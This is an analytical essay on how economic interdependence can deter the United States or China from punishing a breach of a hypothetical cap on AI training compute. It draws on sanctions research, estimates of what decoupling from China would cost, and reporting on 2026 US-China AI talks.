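# Self-deterrence: how economic ties restrain states from punishing a major AI power

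## What self-deterrence is and how it weakens a threat

Self-deterrence is a state's decision not to punish another state, or to punish it less, because it expects the punishment to hurt its own interests too much. Scholars of economic sanctions have long known that a government that cuts off trade with another country also hurts its own exporters and importers. Self-deterrence matters for AI because the two countries with the most reason to want limits on each other's AI development, the United States and China, also trade heavily with each other.

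Suppose the United States and China had agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime of this kind, in which states forbid training runs above a threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. American inspectors then find a Chinese data centre training a model well above the cap, though Chinese inspectors could as easily find an American one. Washington could stop selling China chips, raise tariffs, or shut Chinese firms out of American banks. Each of these measures would also hurt American companies, and China could retaliate. If the president only protests because of the likely economic cost, the United States has deterred itself. If Beijing expected only a protest, the threat of punishment gave it little reason to respect the cap.

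The case is hypothetical because, as of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement on AI limits (restrictions on developing or using AI). Their September summit in Washington ended without one (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The two countries did agree to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

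The leaders came closest to a limit at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would restrict the use of AI in war but not the training of models. Bessent's remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), include nothing about inspections or penalties.

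### Other reasons for doing nothing

A self-deterred government believes the evidence of a breach and wants the breach to stop, but holds back because of what the penalty would do to its own economy and its later bargaining position. A government may also let a breach pass for reasons other than self-deterrence. It may fear a war. If China threatened to blockade Taiwan in response to a tariff and Washington backed off, Chinese military force would have deterred Washington. It may doubt the evidence, for example if it can't tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an old one. Or it may not much mind the breach, perhaps because it plans to cheat as well.

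A rough test of self-deterrence is to ask whether the state would punish if doing so cost it nothing. A self-deterred state would, while a state that doubted the evidence or didn't care about the breach would still do nothing. The test is hard to apply because inaction looks the same from the outside whatever the reason. Showing that costs were the reason requires evidence of what officials weighed, such as a sanction that covers most of a country's trade but exempts the one product the punishing state can't do without.

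The political scientist Robert Jervis used "self-deterrence" more narrowly, for states frightened by dangers they have imagined, as when the British expected German attacks to destroy London as soon as a world war broke out. In the trade case, the fear need not be mistaken. The expected cost of punishing a breach may be real, and avoiding it may be sensible for any single breach, but the threat of punishment weakens when the other side knows this.

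### Export controls, chips and rare earths

Many of the penalties at issue are export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs them under a 2018 law that limits them to national security and some foreign policy aims. In October 2022, it imposed controls on sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also claimed authority over foreign products made with American technology, which for a time included Dutch chipmaking machines. China modelled its own 2020 export control law on the American system. This history comes from *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

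Advanced chips here are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of them, and a few factories make nearly all of the best ones. The best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. Its second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in late November 2026, according to AsiaOne.

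Rare earths are a group of seventeen metals that go into strong magnets, and so into motors, electronics and weapons. Despite the name, many of them are fairly common in the ground. Refining them is the hard part, and China does most of it. Refined rare earths and advanced chips are both chokepoints: goods that one country largely controls and that others cannot quickly replace. (For chips "one country" is a little generous to the United States, which depends on its allies' factories and machines.)

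### What punishment costs the punisher

The first cost is lost trade. Exporters lose sales, and importers pay more or go without. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 54 percent reported losing business because the government had been slow to grant export licences. This is evidence that the cost exists, but it is a poor guide to how large the cost would be if Washington cut trade on purpose, because the survey measured the effects of ordinary delay and the companies had an incentive to complain.

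The second kind of harm is retaliation. When the United States raised tariffs steeply in April 2025, China added several rare earths to its list of controlled exports, and shipments immediately slowed to every country, not just the United States. Retaliation counts as self-deterrence because the punishing state still weighs the harm it would suffer against the value of the penalty, and no military force is needed. The term is a bit of a stretch, though, because the target is making a threat of its own.

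The third harm takes longer to appear. A country that loses a supplier looks for another or builds its own, so the same threat works less well the next time. In 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software for a few weeks. According to CSIS, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software firms, and the push continued after Washington lifted the restriction. The restriction therefore weakened US leverage, though it is hard to say by how much, because China had wanted to stop depending on American technology long before 2025 and would have spent some of that money anyway. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 as they tried to build their own chips, though Bessent also thought they were probably many years behind.

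Fear of this third cost may lead a government with one very strong penalty to save it for a graver breach, because if it used the penalty now, the target would learn to do without the product. If the government reasons this way at every breach, it never uses the penalty.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

How much a cut in trade hurts a state depends on how long the state has had to adjust. In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much the cut hurts at once, before the state can adjust. Vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the state has changed its policies and found other suppliers or buyers.

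The United States is sensitive to losing Chinese holiday decorations, for example, but hardly vulnerable. If China stopped selling them to the United States in October, American shops would lose sales that December, but by the following year factories elsewhere could make most of them at a somewhat higher price.

Losing access to refined rare earths does lasting harm. China introduced its export controls in April 2025. In September 2026, about seventeen months later, Wu reported that the White House was still working with Beijing to return shipments to what it called "appropriate levels". If the United States had a good alternative, it would presumably have stopped asking by then.

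The distinction matters on both sides of a dispute. A punishing state that is only sensitive faces a few bad months, which it can soften by stockpiling beforehand. If it is vulnerable, its losses last as long as the dispute. The target's vulnerability determines how much lasting harm a penalty can do to it, and the third cost above is the decline in that vulnerability as the target finds substitutes. Sensitivity can still matter more to a government than vulnerability does. A government with an election in five months may care much more about this winter's prices than about where the country will buy its magnets in three years.

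### Two conditions

Two conditions combine these pieces, and both are simplifications. They treat a government as a single actor with one set of gains and losses, although the exporters who lose sales and the officials who want to stop the breach are different people. Formal models of sanctions, such as the one in Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), treat the matter more carefully.

The punishing state acts if:

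gain from curbing the breach + gain from keeping its word > lost trade + retaliation + lost future leverage

The gain from curbing the breach is whatever the state expects to win by stopping the forbidden training or making it harder. Much of this gain may be lost once the developer has trained the model, because, as Barnett points out, it may be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy is gone. A penalty imposed after the training run may therefore curb very little of that breach, though it could still hinder the next one. The state's remaining gain comes mostly from keeping its word, which is the value of having this violator and other observers believe it next time.

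Now the violator's side. It complies if:

probability of detection × probability of a response × harm from the response > gain from cheating

Self-deterrence affects the middle term, the probability of a response. This probability is the violator's estimate of how likely the first condition is to hold, so every loss that the punishing state would suffer by responding also lowers the penalty that the violator expects.

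Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a full trade penalty would do 100 units of harm and inspectors catch a breach 80 percent of the time. If the violator thinks a response is 90 percent likely, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. If it thinks a response is only 20 percent likely, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16. A state that stood to gain 40 from cheating would comply in the first case and cheat in the second, even though the inspections and the penalty on paper are the same. It would cheat whenever it thought a response was less than 50 percent likely.

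Better inspection does little to fix this. When a response is only 20 percent likely, perfect detection raises the expected penalty from 16 to 20. Much work on AI agreements reasonably concerns verification, since states can't punish a breach they haven't found. But once detection is fairly reliable, the expected penalty depends far more on how states respond to what inspectors report. Barnett lists a "lack of deterrence and enforcement" separately from failures of monitoring among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

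With these numbers, the expected penalty can never exceed 80, even if the response is certain. If a state believes that breaking the cap is worth 90 to it, because it expects the model to bring a large military or economic lead, the threat will not make it comply. Self-deterrence makes no difference in this case, because even the full penalty is smaller than the expected gain.

Self-deterrence can also weaken a threat without making a response any less likely. If a full trade cut would bring the punishing state gains of 50 and costs of 65, the state won't impose it. A milder measure that spares the goods it most needs might bring gains of 22 and costs of 15, so the state will almost always impose that instead. But if the milder measure does the violator a harm of only 30, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 30, or about 22, which is not much more than the 16 expected from a harsh penalty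 that is hardly ever imposed. A state may therefore respond to every breach and still deter very few, so how often governments impose sanctions is weak evidence of how far they hold themselves back.

All of these probabilities are the violator's beliefs, and they can be wrong. If Beijing overrates how much a trade cut would hurt the United States, it may break the cap even though Washington would have responded, and both countries would then be hurt by a penalty that was meant never to be used. Beijing could also underrate that harm and be deterred by a threat that Washington would not have carried out.

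A state that expects penalties can also work on the first condition in advance, by raising the economic losses that others would suffer if they punished it. Gerard DiPippo and Jude Blanchette argue in CSIS's *Sunk Costs* that China already does this. They say Beijing knows how exposed foreign firms and investors are to its economy and tries to sustain that exposure to deter sanctions. *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook*, from the research institute RAND, uses "deterrence by dependence" to describe China's use of lopsided trade ties to discourage hostile acts. On this account, the target partly creates the costs in the first condition, and it can add to them for years before it breaks any agreement.

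## The view that trade ties make threats against a major power empty

Some analysts think that a trade threat against a country as large as China is nearly empty. They argue that a penalty heavy enough to hurt a major economy would also badly hurt the state that imposed it. Much of that harm would fall on companies and allied governments, which have the means to resist. The target knows this, so it doesn't expect the penalty and doesn't change its plans.

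Most of the evidence comes from a debate among analysts about whether the threat of sanctions could deter China from blockading or invading Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. An invasion is much graver than a data centre exceeding a computing cap, so not everything in that debate applies to AI limits.

The writer Christopher Vassallo made the case bluntly in 2022. The National Interest's *Russia-Like Sanctions Won’t Work on China* appeared soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when European governments had frozen Russian assets but were still paying about $700 million a day for Russian oil and gas. Vassallo argued that energy was the only part of Russia's economy that resembled China's. In China's case, farm goods, textiles, microelectronics, medicines and finance all looked like Russian energy. Plans for financial war with China therefore expected a president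 to cause devastation "too self-defeating to be considered successful". (The European Union banned most Russian oil later that year, so the comparison is weaker than it looked at the time.)

Other writers make the claim more cautiously. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) said only that trade links probably make it harder to impose strong sanctions without hardship at home. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the United States can't use its full financial power against China, because that power comes from the same dollar system that connects the two economies.

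### What a break with China would cost

The main figures come from three studies. The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a June 2023 report with the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much trade and investment would be put at risk by sanctions from the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan). *Retaliation and Resilience* (Wright, Kratz and colleagues, 2024) also examines how China could retaliate. *What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates how much poorer it would make countries if the West stopped trading with China altogether.

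| Study | Scenario | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | G7 cuts off China's central bank and four largest commercial banks | Trade and investment at risk | At least $3 trillion |
| Atlantic Council | G7 restricts trade with several major Chinese industries | Trade at risk, in both directions | At least $378 billion |
| Atlantic Council | G7 sanctions China's two largest aerospace companies | G7 exports at risk | $2.2 billion, plus $33 billion if China retaliates |
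| Wright and colleagues | Dispute between the United States and China only | US exports at risk | More than $79 billion |
| Wright and colleagues | G7-wide sanctions and Chinese retaliation | G7 exports, imports and direct investment at risk | $358 billion, $477 billion and $460 billion |
| Baqaee and colleagues | All trade stops between the West and a bloc of China and Russia | German national spending lost | About 5% at first, 3–4% over a year, 1.3% in the long run |

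The best-known figure, $3 trillion, is a rough estimate. Chinese banks don't systematically report how much foreign trade they handle, so the Atlantic Council assumed that the four banks' share of that trade matched their share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. In the published data, the four banks held about $586 billion of the $1.5 trillion in foreign assets, or 39 percent. China's foreign trade and cross-border investment flows came to about $7.9 trillion a year, and 39 percent of that is $3.1 trillion, close to the Atlantic Council's total.

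The $3 trillion is the value of transactions that the four banks could no longer handle, not money lost, although Magnier reported it in the South China Morning Post as a "toll on the global economy". The Atlantic Council itself expects Chinese traders to move to other banks eventually, so many of the transactions would still happen, but late or at a higher price.

Suppose a German factory buys €100 of Chinese parts, so the trade at risk is €100. If the factory can buy the same parts in Vietnam for €110, it loses €10. If nobody else makes them and the assembly line stops, it could lose €1,000. Trade at risk can therefore be far above or far below the true loss. In 2022, when much of China was under lockdown, a shortage of wire connectors delayed Boeing 737 production, although a connector costs almost nothing compared with an aircraft.

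The totals also include China's losses, so they should not be quoted as the cost to the G7 of punishing China. Of the $378 billion in the table, $153 billion is G7 production that goes into Chinese industry, and the other $225 billion is Chinese production for G7 customers. The G7 production supports about 1.3 million G7 jobs, while more than 15 million Chinese jobs depend on exports in the industries concerned. Adding up the three figures for G7-wide sanctions makes no sense either, because exports and imports are yearly flows and the $460 billion is the stock of assets that companies already own in China.

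Baqaee and colleagues measure lost income more directly. Their model covers 43 countries and 56 industries, with data on what each industry buys from the others. In the model, they stop all trade between the two blocs, let prices adjust, and record the fall in what each country's households, government and investors can spend. The result depends mostly on how easily buyers can switch to suppliers in other countries. They assume that switching is very hard in the first few months and becomes about eight times easier in the long run, so the German loss shrinks from 5 percent to 1.3 percent.

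In 2019 Germany's trade with China, imports plus exports, was worth about 4.9 percent of German national spending. In the first few months the modelled loss is about as large as this trade, and in the long run it is about a quarter as large. The comparison is rough because the model also cuts off Russia. Germany is therefore far more sensitive than vulnerable. The United States is even less exposed, with a long-run loss of about 0.5 percent. China loses 4.8 percent over the first year and about 2 percent in the long run, and it loses more than Germany or the United States in every scenario Baqaee and colleagues study.

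These estimates may be too low, because the model leaves out how falling spending puts people out of work, which reduces spending further. Baqaee and colleagues suggest that this could raise Germany's early loss to about 6.5 percent. They still call the costs severe but manageable. GPPi's *Calculating the Costs of Decoupling* (2023), a critique from a Berlin think tank, disputes that they are manageable. It points out that a war over Taiwan would also close shipping lanes, halt Taiwanese chip factories that nobody can replace, and cause panic in financial markets.

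GPPi is right about a war, but most of those losses would come from the fighting, not the sanctions, and a breach of an AI cap wouldn't close shipping lanes. The narrower estimate is probably the better guide for AI limits, even though it assumes a far harsher penalty than anyone is likely to propose over a data centre. GPPi's other objection, that a loss economists consider manageable may not be manageable for a government, does apply to AI limits. GPPi notes that support for the German far right rose above 20 percent after earlier crises that Germany had supposedly managed well.

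### Whether a smaller penalty would do

Even if a full break is too expensive, a government could choose a smaller penalty. Defenders of the empty-threat view reply, with good reason, that the penalties a government can afford don't hurt the target. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun for serving Iranian banks, at very little cost to the world economy. But Kunlun could still deal with every other Chinese bank, and according to the Atlantic Council it kept serving Iran.

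*No Winners in This Game* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reaches much the same conclusion by a different method, without giving an overall cost figure. CNAS reviewed possible measures sector by sector and found the American options for harsh sanctions "severely constrained". It then ran strategy games in which players used sanctions during an imagined conflict. The games suggested that limited sanctions were less likely to change Chinese policy, while the United States and its partners might avoid severe ones because they couldn't predict the damage to themselves. Such games show how informed people reason about a choice, but they are weak evidence of what a real government would do.

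Some sanctions fall between the two extremes. Only 14 of the 82 main suppliers for China's C919 airliner were in China, and every airliner that China makes uses foreign engines. Sanctions on China's two largest aerospace companies would set back its national ambition to build airliners, and would directly cost the G7 $2.2 billion in exports. Boeing, Airbus and other exporters could lose $33 billion if China stopped buying from them. The total cost therefore depends mostly on how China responds.

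Economic ties can deter China from retaliating, just as they can deter other states from punishing it. Wright and colleagues estimate that nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on G7 demand, and they think Beijing is unlikely to answer every measure in kind. Nephew (2019), in *China and Economic Sanctions*, found that China usually preferred denying foreign companies future business to cutting off existing trade, a choice that spared its own firms. But Wright and colleagues also expect China to target goods, such as rare earths and drug ingredients, where it can do a lot of harm to others and little to itself. Its rare earth controls of April 2025 fit that prediction.

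The dilemma between cheap and painful measures also assumes that a penalty works by making the target suffer. A constraining sanction instead makes the forbidden activity itself harder, whether or not the target gives in. An example would be withholding chips from a country that is training a forbidden model. CNAS is not very hopeful about such measures, because it judges that they take a long time to work and that the United States can't target China's semiconductor industry without risking its own supplies. Still, the delay is less of a problem in a contest over AI that may last for years than in the weeks before an invasion.

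### How quickly countries find substitutes

Estimates made before a cut-off may overstate the harm, because it is hard to foresee how companies will adapt when they have no choice. Baqaee and colleagues discuss China's 2010 embargo on rare earth exports to Japan, which had almost no other supplier. Japanese glassmakers began to recycle their polishing powder. Some headphone makers, which had used rare earths only because they were cheap, stopped using them. Other producers took two years to enter the market, and the overall cost to Japan was fairly small.

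That example offers limited reassurance, because some researchers doubt that the embargo ever fully took effect, and a partial embargo would also have done Japan little harm. The United States has had trouble replacing Chinese rare earths since 2025, which suggests that adjustment can be difficult. Whole economies seem to adjust faster than early estimates imply, except when they lose access to a few goods that are hard to replace. A punishing state should worry more about those goods than about its total trade with China.

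### Companies and allies

The losses also fall unevenly across industries, which national averages don't show. The ifo Institute's *A Trade War with China Would Cost Germany Six Times as Much* (2022) estimates that German carmakers would lose about 8.5 percent of the value they produce, and machinery makers about 4.3 percent. Industries facing such losses will lobby hard against the penalty, while most people who gain from a working AI limit will never notice the gain.

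Vassallo's *Economic Interdependence Will Not Deter U.S.-China War*, written for the Marathon Initiative, a policy group, cites Britain in 1914 as a precedent. Britain had planned to cripple the German economy as soon as war broke out, and the Cabinet had authorised the navy in advance to do it. When war came, ministers feared the plan would worsen a financial crisis that had already begun, and business interests opposed it. The government dropped the plan and nearly abandoned an ordinary blockade too.

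But Britain did blockade Germany, and it tightened the blockade as the war went on. Costs and lobbying delayed and weakened the blockade but didn't prevent it. Britain was at war, however, and a government that wanted to punish a forbidden training run would have a much weaker argument for overruling its banks and exporters.

Allies may be harder to persuade than companies. Shatz, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency*, considered a case in which China seemed likely to blockade or invade Taiwan within three to six months. They concluded that Australia, Japan and Britain were highly unlikely to join sanctions before an attack unless the United States pressed them hard. CNAS's *Whither the Coalition?* (2026) found little appetite for advance sanctions in Germany, India or Singapore. People the researchers consulted in all three countries also doubted that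 the Trump administration was committed to Taiwan.

This affects the cost estimates because Baqaee and colleagues assume that the whole Western bloc acts together. If the United States acted alone, China could trade more with Europe and would suffer less than the model predicts. But allied governments don't have a complete veto. CNAS notes that foreign companies often obey American sanctions that their own governments haven't adopted, because they need access to the dollar.

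### What Beijing expects

The argument's weakest claim is that China doesn't believe the threat. In the CSIS analysis *Sunk Costs*, DiPippo and Blanchette say that Chinese analysts expect American sanctions in a Taiwan crisis, and infer that China's leaders probably do too. They are pessimistic about sanctions for a different reason. If Beijing has already taken sanctions into account when weighing an attack, repeating the threat gives it no new reason to hold back. To change Beijing's mind in a crisis, sanctions would have to come earlier or be harsher than it expects, and Western governments would find such sanctions the hardest to agree on.

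DiPippo and Blanchette therefore think that sanctions may work as a standing deterrent but are less likely to stop a leader who is close to acting. The threat of sanctions could still have a considerable effect, and may be part of the reason China has not attacked Taiwan, although nobody can observe this directly. People who cite *Sunk Costs* as proof that threats against China are empty have misread it, because a government that expects to be penalized does not think the threat is a bluff.

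It is less clear how severe a penalty Beijing expects, and from whom. *Hard, fast, and where it hurts*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing has probably not accounted for sanctions from the European Union, so a European threat could make a large difference. This is compatible with the CSIS argument if Beijing expects Washington to act but doubts that Europe would. Michael Hirson, a former US Treasury attaché in China, writes in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of Countersanctions Strategies* that the speed and unity of the Western response to Russia in 2022 stunned many people in China. Beijing presumably took the threat more seriously afterwards, though quarrels between Washington and its allies since 2025 may have partly reversed this.

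China's preparations are some evidence that it doesn't consider the threat empty. Wright and colleagues report a rapidly growing number of Chinese payment projects designed with Western sanctions in mind. But a government might build such systems as a cheap precaution even if it thought sanctions were improbable, so the projects show only that Beijing thinks sanctions are possible.

Even a small chance of a penalty can deter if the penalty is large. Baqaee and colleagues put China's loss from a complete break at 4.8 percent of national spending over the first year. If Beijing thought a complete break 20 percent likely, its expected loss would be about 1 percent, which is a lot to risk for one training run unless it expected something extraordinary from the resulting model. At 2 percent, the expected loss would be about 0.1 percent, and Beijing might well take the risk.

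For a breach of AI limits, the true figure is probably nearer the low end. Nearly all the officials and experts the Atlantic Council interviewed agreed that sanctions would follow an invasion of Taiwan, but they disagreed about lesser actions, such as a cyberattack or a partial quarantine of the island. A data centre over the cap would be more like those lesser cases, with disputed evidence and no deaths, and China would have good reason to keep it that way.

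Vassallo's two pieces recommend different remedies. The National Interest article recommends reducing trade with China in strategic sectors so that a president could again use sanctions without too much harm to the United States. The Marathon Initiative paper calls a single-minded focus on decoupling misguided and recommends making China depend more on the United States, especially for food and energy, than the United States depends on China. The second recommendation is more convincing because reducing trade, though it makes punishing China less harmful to the United States, also leaves the United States with less to withhold.

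## The view that states will pay the price when enough is at stake

Governments often impose sanctions that cost their own companies money. Between 1992 and 1996 the United States imposed or threatened sanctions sixty times, and Drezner cites an estimate that they cost the country close to $20 billion a year in lost exports. That was only about a quarter of one percent of the American economy, so it doesn't show that Washington would accept losses on the scale of a break with China. But cost alone doesn't rule out sanctions. Research suggests that a government may pay because the target is a rival, because paying proves that it is serious, or because the sanction is worth more to it than it costs.

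### Why rivals punish each other more readily

Drezner begins with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, yet it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to make it stop building new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the June 1992 election, and the next government agreed to freeze new settlements. Israel conceded more than Iraq, although it faced much milder pressure, from a single country and with no military threat.

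Drezner explains the difference with a model in which each side considers how much it would lose in a deadlock, where the sanctions continue and neither side gives way, and how many future disputes it expects with the same country. A government that expects many disputes cares about its reputation for toughness and whether it is gaining or losing strength relative to the other side, while one that expects few mostly considers its immediate losses.

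An example with invented numbers shows how this works, though Drezner's own model is more elaborate. Suppose that under a trade ban the punishing state would lose 10 and the target 12. If the two are friends, the punishing state counts only its own loss of 10 and would rather leave trade alone. If they are rivals, it also counts part of the target's loss as its own gain. If that part is nine-tenths, deadlock is worth 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 0.8 to the punishing state, slightly better than carrying on as before.

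The target makes a similar calculation. To avoid losing 12, it would concede to a friend something worth almost 12. Conceding to a rival also weakens the target in the next dispute. If that triples the loss from every concession, the target will give up something worth at most 4.

The model therefore has four possible outcomes. If sanctions would hurt a friendly target far more than the punishing state, the punishing state threatens them and wins significant concessions. If they would hurt both friends about equally, it makes no threat. Against a rival, a state wins moderate concessions if sanctions would hurt the rival far more. If the difference is small, it still attempts sanctions but wins only minor concessions. The paradox in Drezner's title is that states are most willing to sanction the countries that will concede least.

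The United States and China clearly expect more disputes. Baqaee and colleagues estimate that China would also lose much more than the United States from a complete break, though Chinese controls on rare earths could narrow the gap. Drezner's account suggests that Washington would probably punish a breach of an AI cap and that Beijing would concede only a little in response. Rivalry makes punishment more likely, which should help to deter a breach, but it also gives Beijing more to lose by complying under threat.

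Self-deterrence still occurs in the model, because even a rival holds back if a penalty would hurt it much more than the target. The punishing state compares its loss with the target's, so it may punish even when its own loss is large.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, reported that statistical tests strongly supported it. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, looked at Russia's pressure on the other former Soviet states and found that the model explained the 1990s quite well but was less accurate for the 2000s, when Russian sanctions also worked less well. They tentatively suggest that Russia's early successes drove its neighbours to find other trading partners and sources of energy, which would have reduced Russia's later leverage.

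### What a government proves by accepting a cost

When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States had already agreed to sell it 25 million tons of grain during 1980. President Jimmy Carter stopped part of the sale. *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (Baldwin 1999) argues that the embargo made Carter's objection more credible than a diplomatic protest would have, because it cost the United States something. Critics said that Carter should have left the grain trade alone, but Baldwin points out that "doing nothing" would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record.

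Baldwin argues more broadly that governments choose between options that may all be bad. A sanction can be sensible even if it is expensive and unlikely to work, provided that war, protest or business as usual would be worse. If the United States caught China training a forbidden model and kept selling China chips, those sales would also do harm.

The political scientist Lisa Martin, whose work Drezner summarises, argues that a great power can persuade other states to join its sanctions by first bearing high costs itself. Doing so might win over some of the reluctant allies that CNAS described.

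In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways to use costs as a signal, sinking costs and tying hands. They have very different effects on a self-deterred state. A government sinks costs when it pays for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it fails to carry out its threat, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold it to. Fearon calls the penalty for breaking such a promise an audience cost.

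The full trade cut described earlier would bring the United States gains of 50 and costs of 65. Punishing a breach would leave it 15 worse off, so it would rather do nothing. Now suppose the president has publicly promised to punish any breach, and breaking that promise would mean a loss of 20 in votes and authority. The president would then punish, because a loss of 15 is smaller than a loss of 20.

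If the government instead spends 20 in advance on a preparation that has no other effect, the money is gone whatever it does next, and punishing still leaves it 15 worse off than doing nothing. The spending may persuade Beijing that Washington is determined, since a government that didn't mean to act would have less reason to spend it, but it doesn't make a reluctant government willing to punish. Sinking costs can therefore help a state that would punish but isn't believed, while a self-deterred state needs to tie its hands.

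In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. This also raises the risk of war, because a leader who has made backing down more damaging to themselves may have to fight if the other side doesn't give way. With trade penalties, the equivalent danger is a trade war that neither side wanted. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders don't always behave as the model predicts.

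Ordinary sanctions probably cost the states that impose them too little to signal much. In *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, Whang and Kim (2015) fitted a signalling game to data on past sanctions. They found that targets rarely changed their view of a state's resolve after it imposed sanctions, and changed it much less than after a military challenge. They argue that sanctions cost too little to distinguish a determined government from a bluffing one. Quek found in experiments, reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, that sunk costs and tied hands could both make a threat more credible when the costs were high.

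These findings count against the signalling argument, because a government worried about its own losses will choose mild sanctions, and the target learns little from those about what the government would do in a graver case. The statistical result may not be reliable, however. Simulations in *Estimating signaling games in international relations* showed that the usual methods for fitting such games to data often fail to recover the right values.

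### Sanctions that repay their cost

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that a state loses by imposing sanctions and accepts that loss for the sake of something else. Kustra (2023), in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, distinguishes sanctions that fit this description from those that don't.

A deterrent sanction works by threatening the target with harm. In Kustra's model, a state that imposes one is always worse off in the short run than if it had done nothing. It does so only to make its next threat believable, and is more likely to do so if it values the future highly. Eaton and Engers, in *Sanctions* (1992), had already shown with a game-theoretic model that a state can win concessions through sanctions that harm both sides, and sometimes through the threat alone. But the punishing state is always tempted to skip the penalty once the breach has happened.

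A constraining sanction can remove this temptation. Kustra imagines a target that divides its income between a forbidden policy and ordinary goods. If the punishing state makes the inputs for the policy scarcer or more expensive, the target buys fewer of them and pursues the policy less. Sometimes the punishing state gains more from this than it loses in trade. It is then better off imposing the sanction, so its threat is credible even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

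Suppose that withholding advanced chips would cost the United States 15 but slow a forbidden training run by an amount worth 22 to it, for an immediate net gain of 7. If a tariff also cost 15 but didn't slow the training, the United States would have to recover the whole 15 through better compliance later. In the condition for punishing set out earlier, the only gain from a sanction that purely deters is the gain from keeping one's word, while a sanction that also constrains the violator adds the gain from curbing the breach.

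In Kustra's model, only sanctions on the inputs to a forbidden policy reliably reduce it. Other sanctions can backfire. If a dictator can no longer buy luxury cars to reward supporters, he may spend the money on the secret police instead. An arms embargo meant to stop a nuclear programme may encourage it, if it makes conventional weapons more expensive and the state replaces them with nuclear ones. By the same reasoning, a broad tariff that made China poorer could lead Beijing to spend either less or more on a forbidden AI model, and the theory doesn't predict which.

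A sanction that benefits the punishing state may also fail to deter, because that state may want to impose it even if the target behaves. In Kustra's model, a threat deters only if the punishing state prefers the target's compliance to the sanction. This could matter a great deal for AI limits. If Beijing believed that Washington would withhold chips whether or not China respected the cap, the threat would give it no reason to respect the cap.

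Sometimes the target gains so much from the forbidden policy that no later penalty would stop it. In the model, the punishing state then imposes the constraining sanction at once and keeps it in place indefinitely, since a warning would only give the target more time. Kustra's main example is the sanctions on al-Qaeda, whose members were willing to die and had little to fear from losing money. The United States imposed those sanctions with a few hours' notice.

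For wider evidence, Kustra uses the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which covers 1945 to 2005. In 34 percent of its 1,412 cases, states imposed sanctions with no recorded threat beforehand. A state that wanted to deter would first have said what it wanted, so Kustra infers that deterrence can't explain these cases and that constraint can.

That inference is weaker than it looks. In *Talking to the Hand* (2021), Morgan and Kobayashi, who both helped compile the dataset, think governments in such cases probably made threats in private, or in public statements that the coders didn't find. A government might also impose sanctions without warning so that the target can't move its money first, or because voters want quick action. The 34 percent doesn't measure how common constraining sanctions are either, because in Kustra's model a state can also threaten such sanctions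 before imposing them.

### Statistical evidence on the punishing state's own costs

Morgan and Kobayashi used the outcomes of 625 threats in TIES to test a bargaining model in which each side bases its decisions partly on what the other stands to lose. For every case, the dataset's coders had judged from news reports and histories whether sanctions would do minor, major or severe harm to each economy.

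| Stage | Cases | What happened | Effect of the punishing state's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat made | 625 | Target gave in, at least partly, in 134 (21%) | Costly threats succeeded less often, but the result is not robust |
| Threat failed | 491 | Punishing state imposed sanctions in 285 (58%) | Expected cost not tested; trade dependence had no clear effect |
| Sanctions imposed | 285 | Target gave in, at least partly, in 93 (33%) | No consistent effect |

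The first row gives some support to the idea that self-deterrence weakens threats. The simplest version of the analysis implies that, in disputes that didn't concern security, about 23 percent of threats succeeded when the expected cost to the punishing state was minor, compared with about 8 percent when it was major or severe. Targets may have doubted that a government would carry out a threat that would hurt it badly. When Morgan and Kobayashi also accounted for trade, alliances and types of government, the estimated effect shrank only slightly, but it was no longer statistically significant with the 434 cases that remained.

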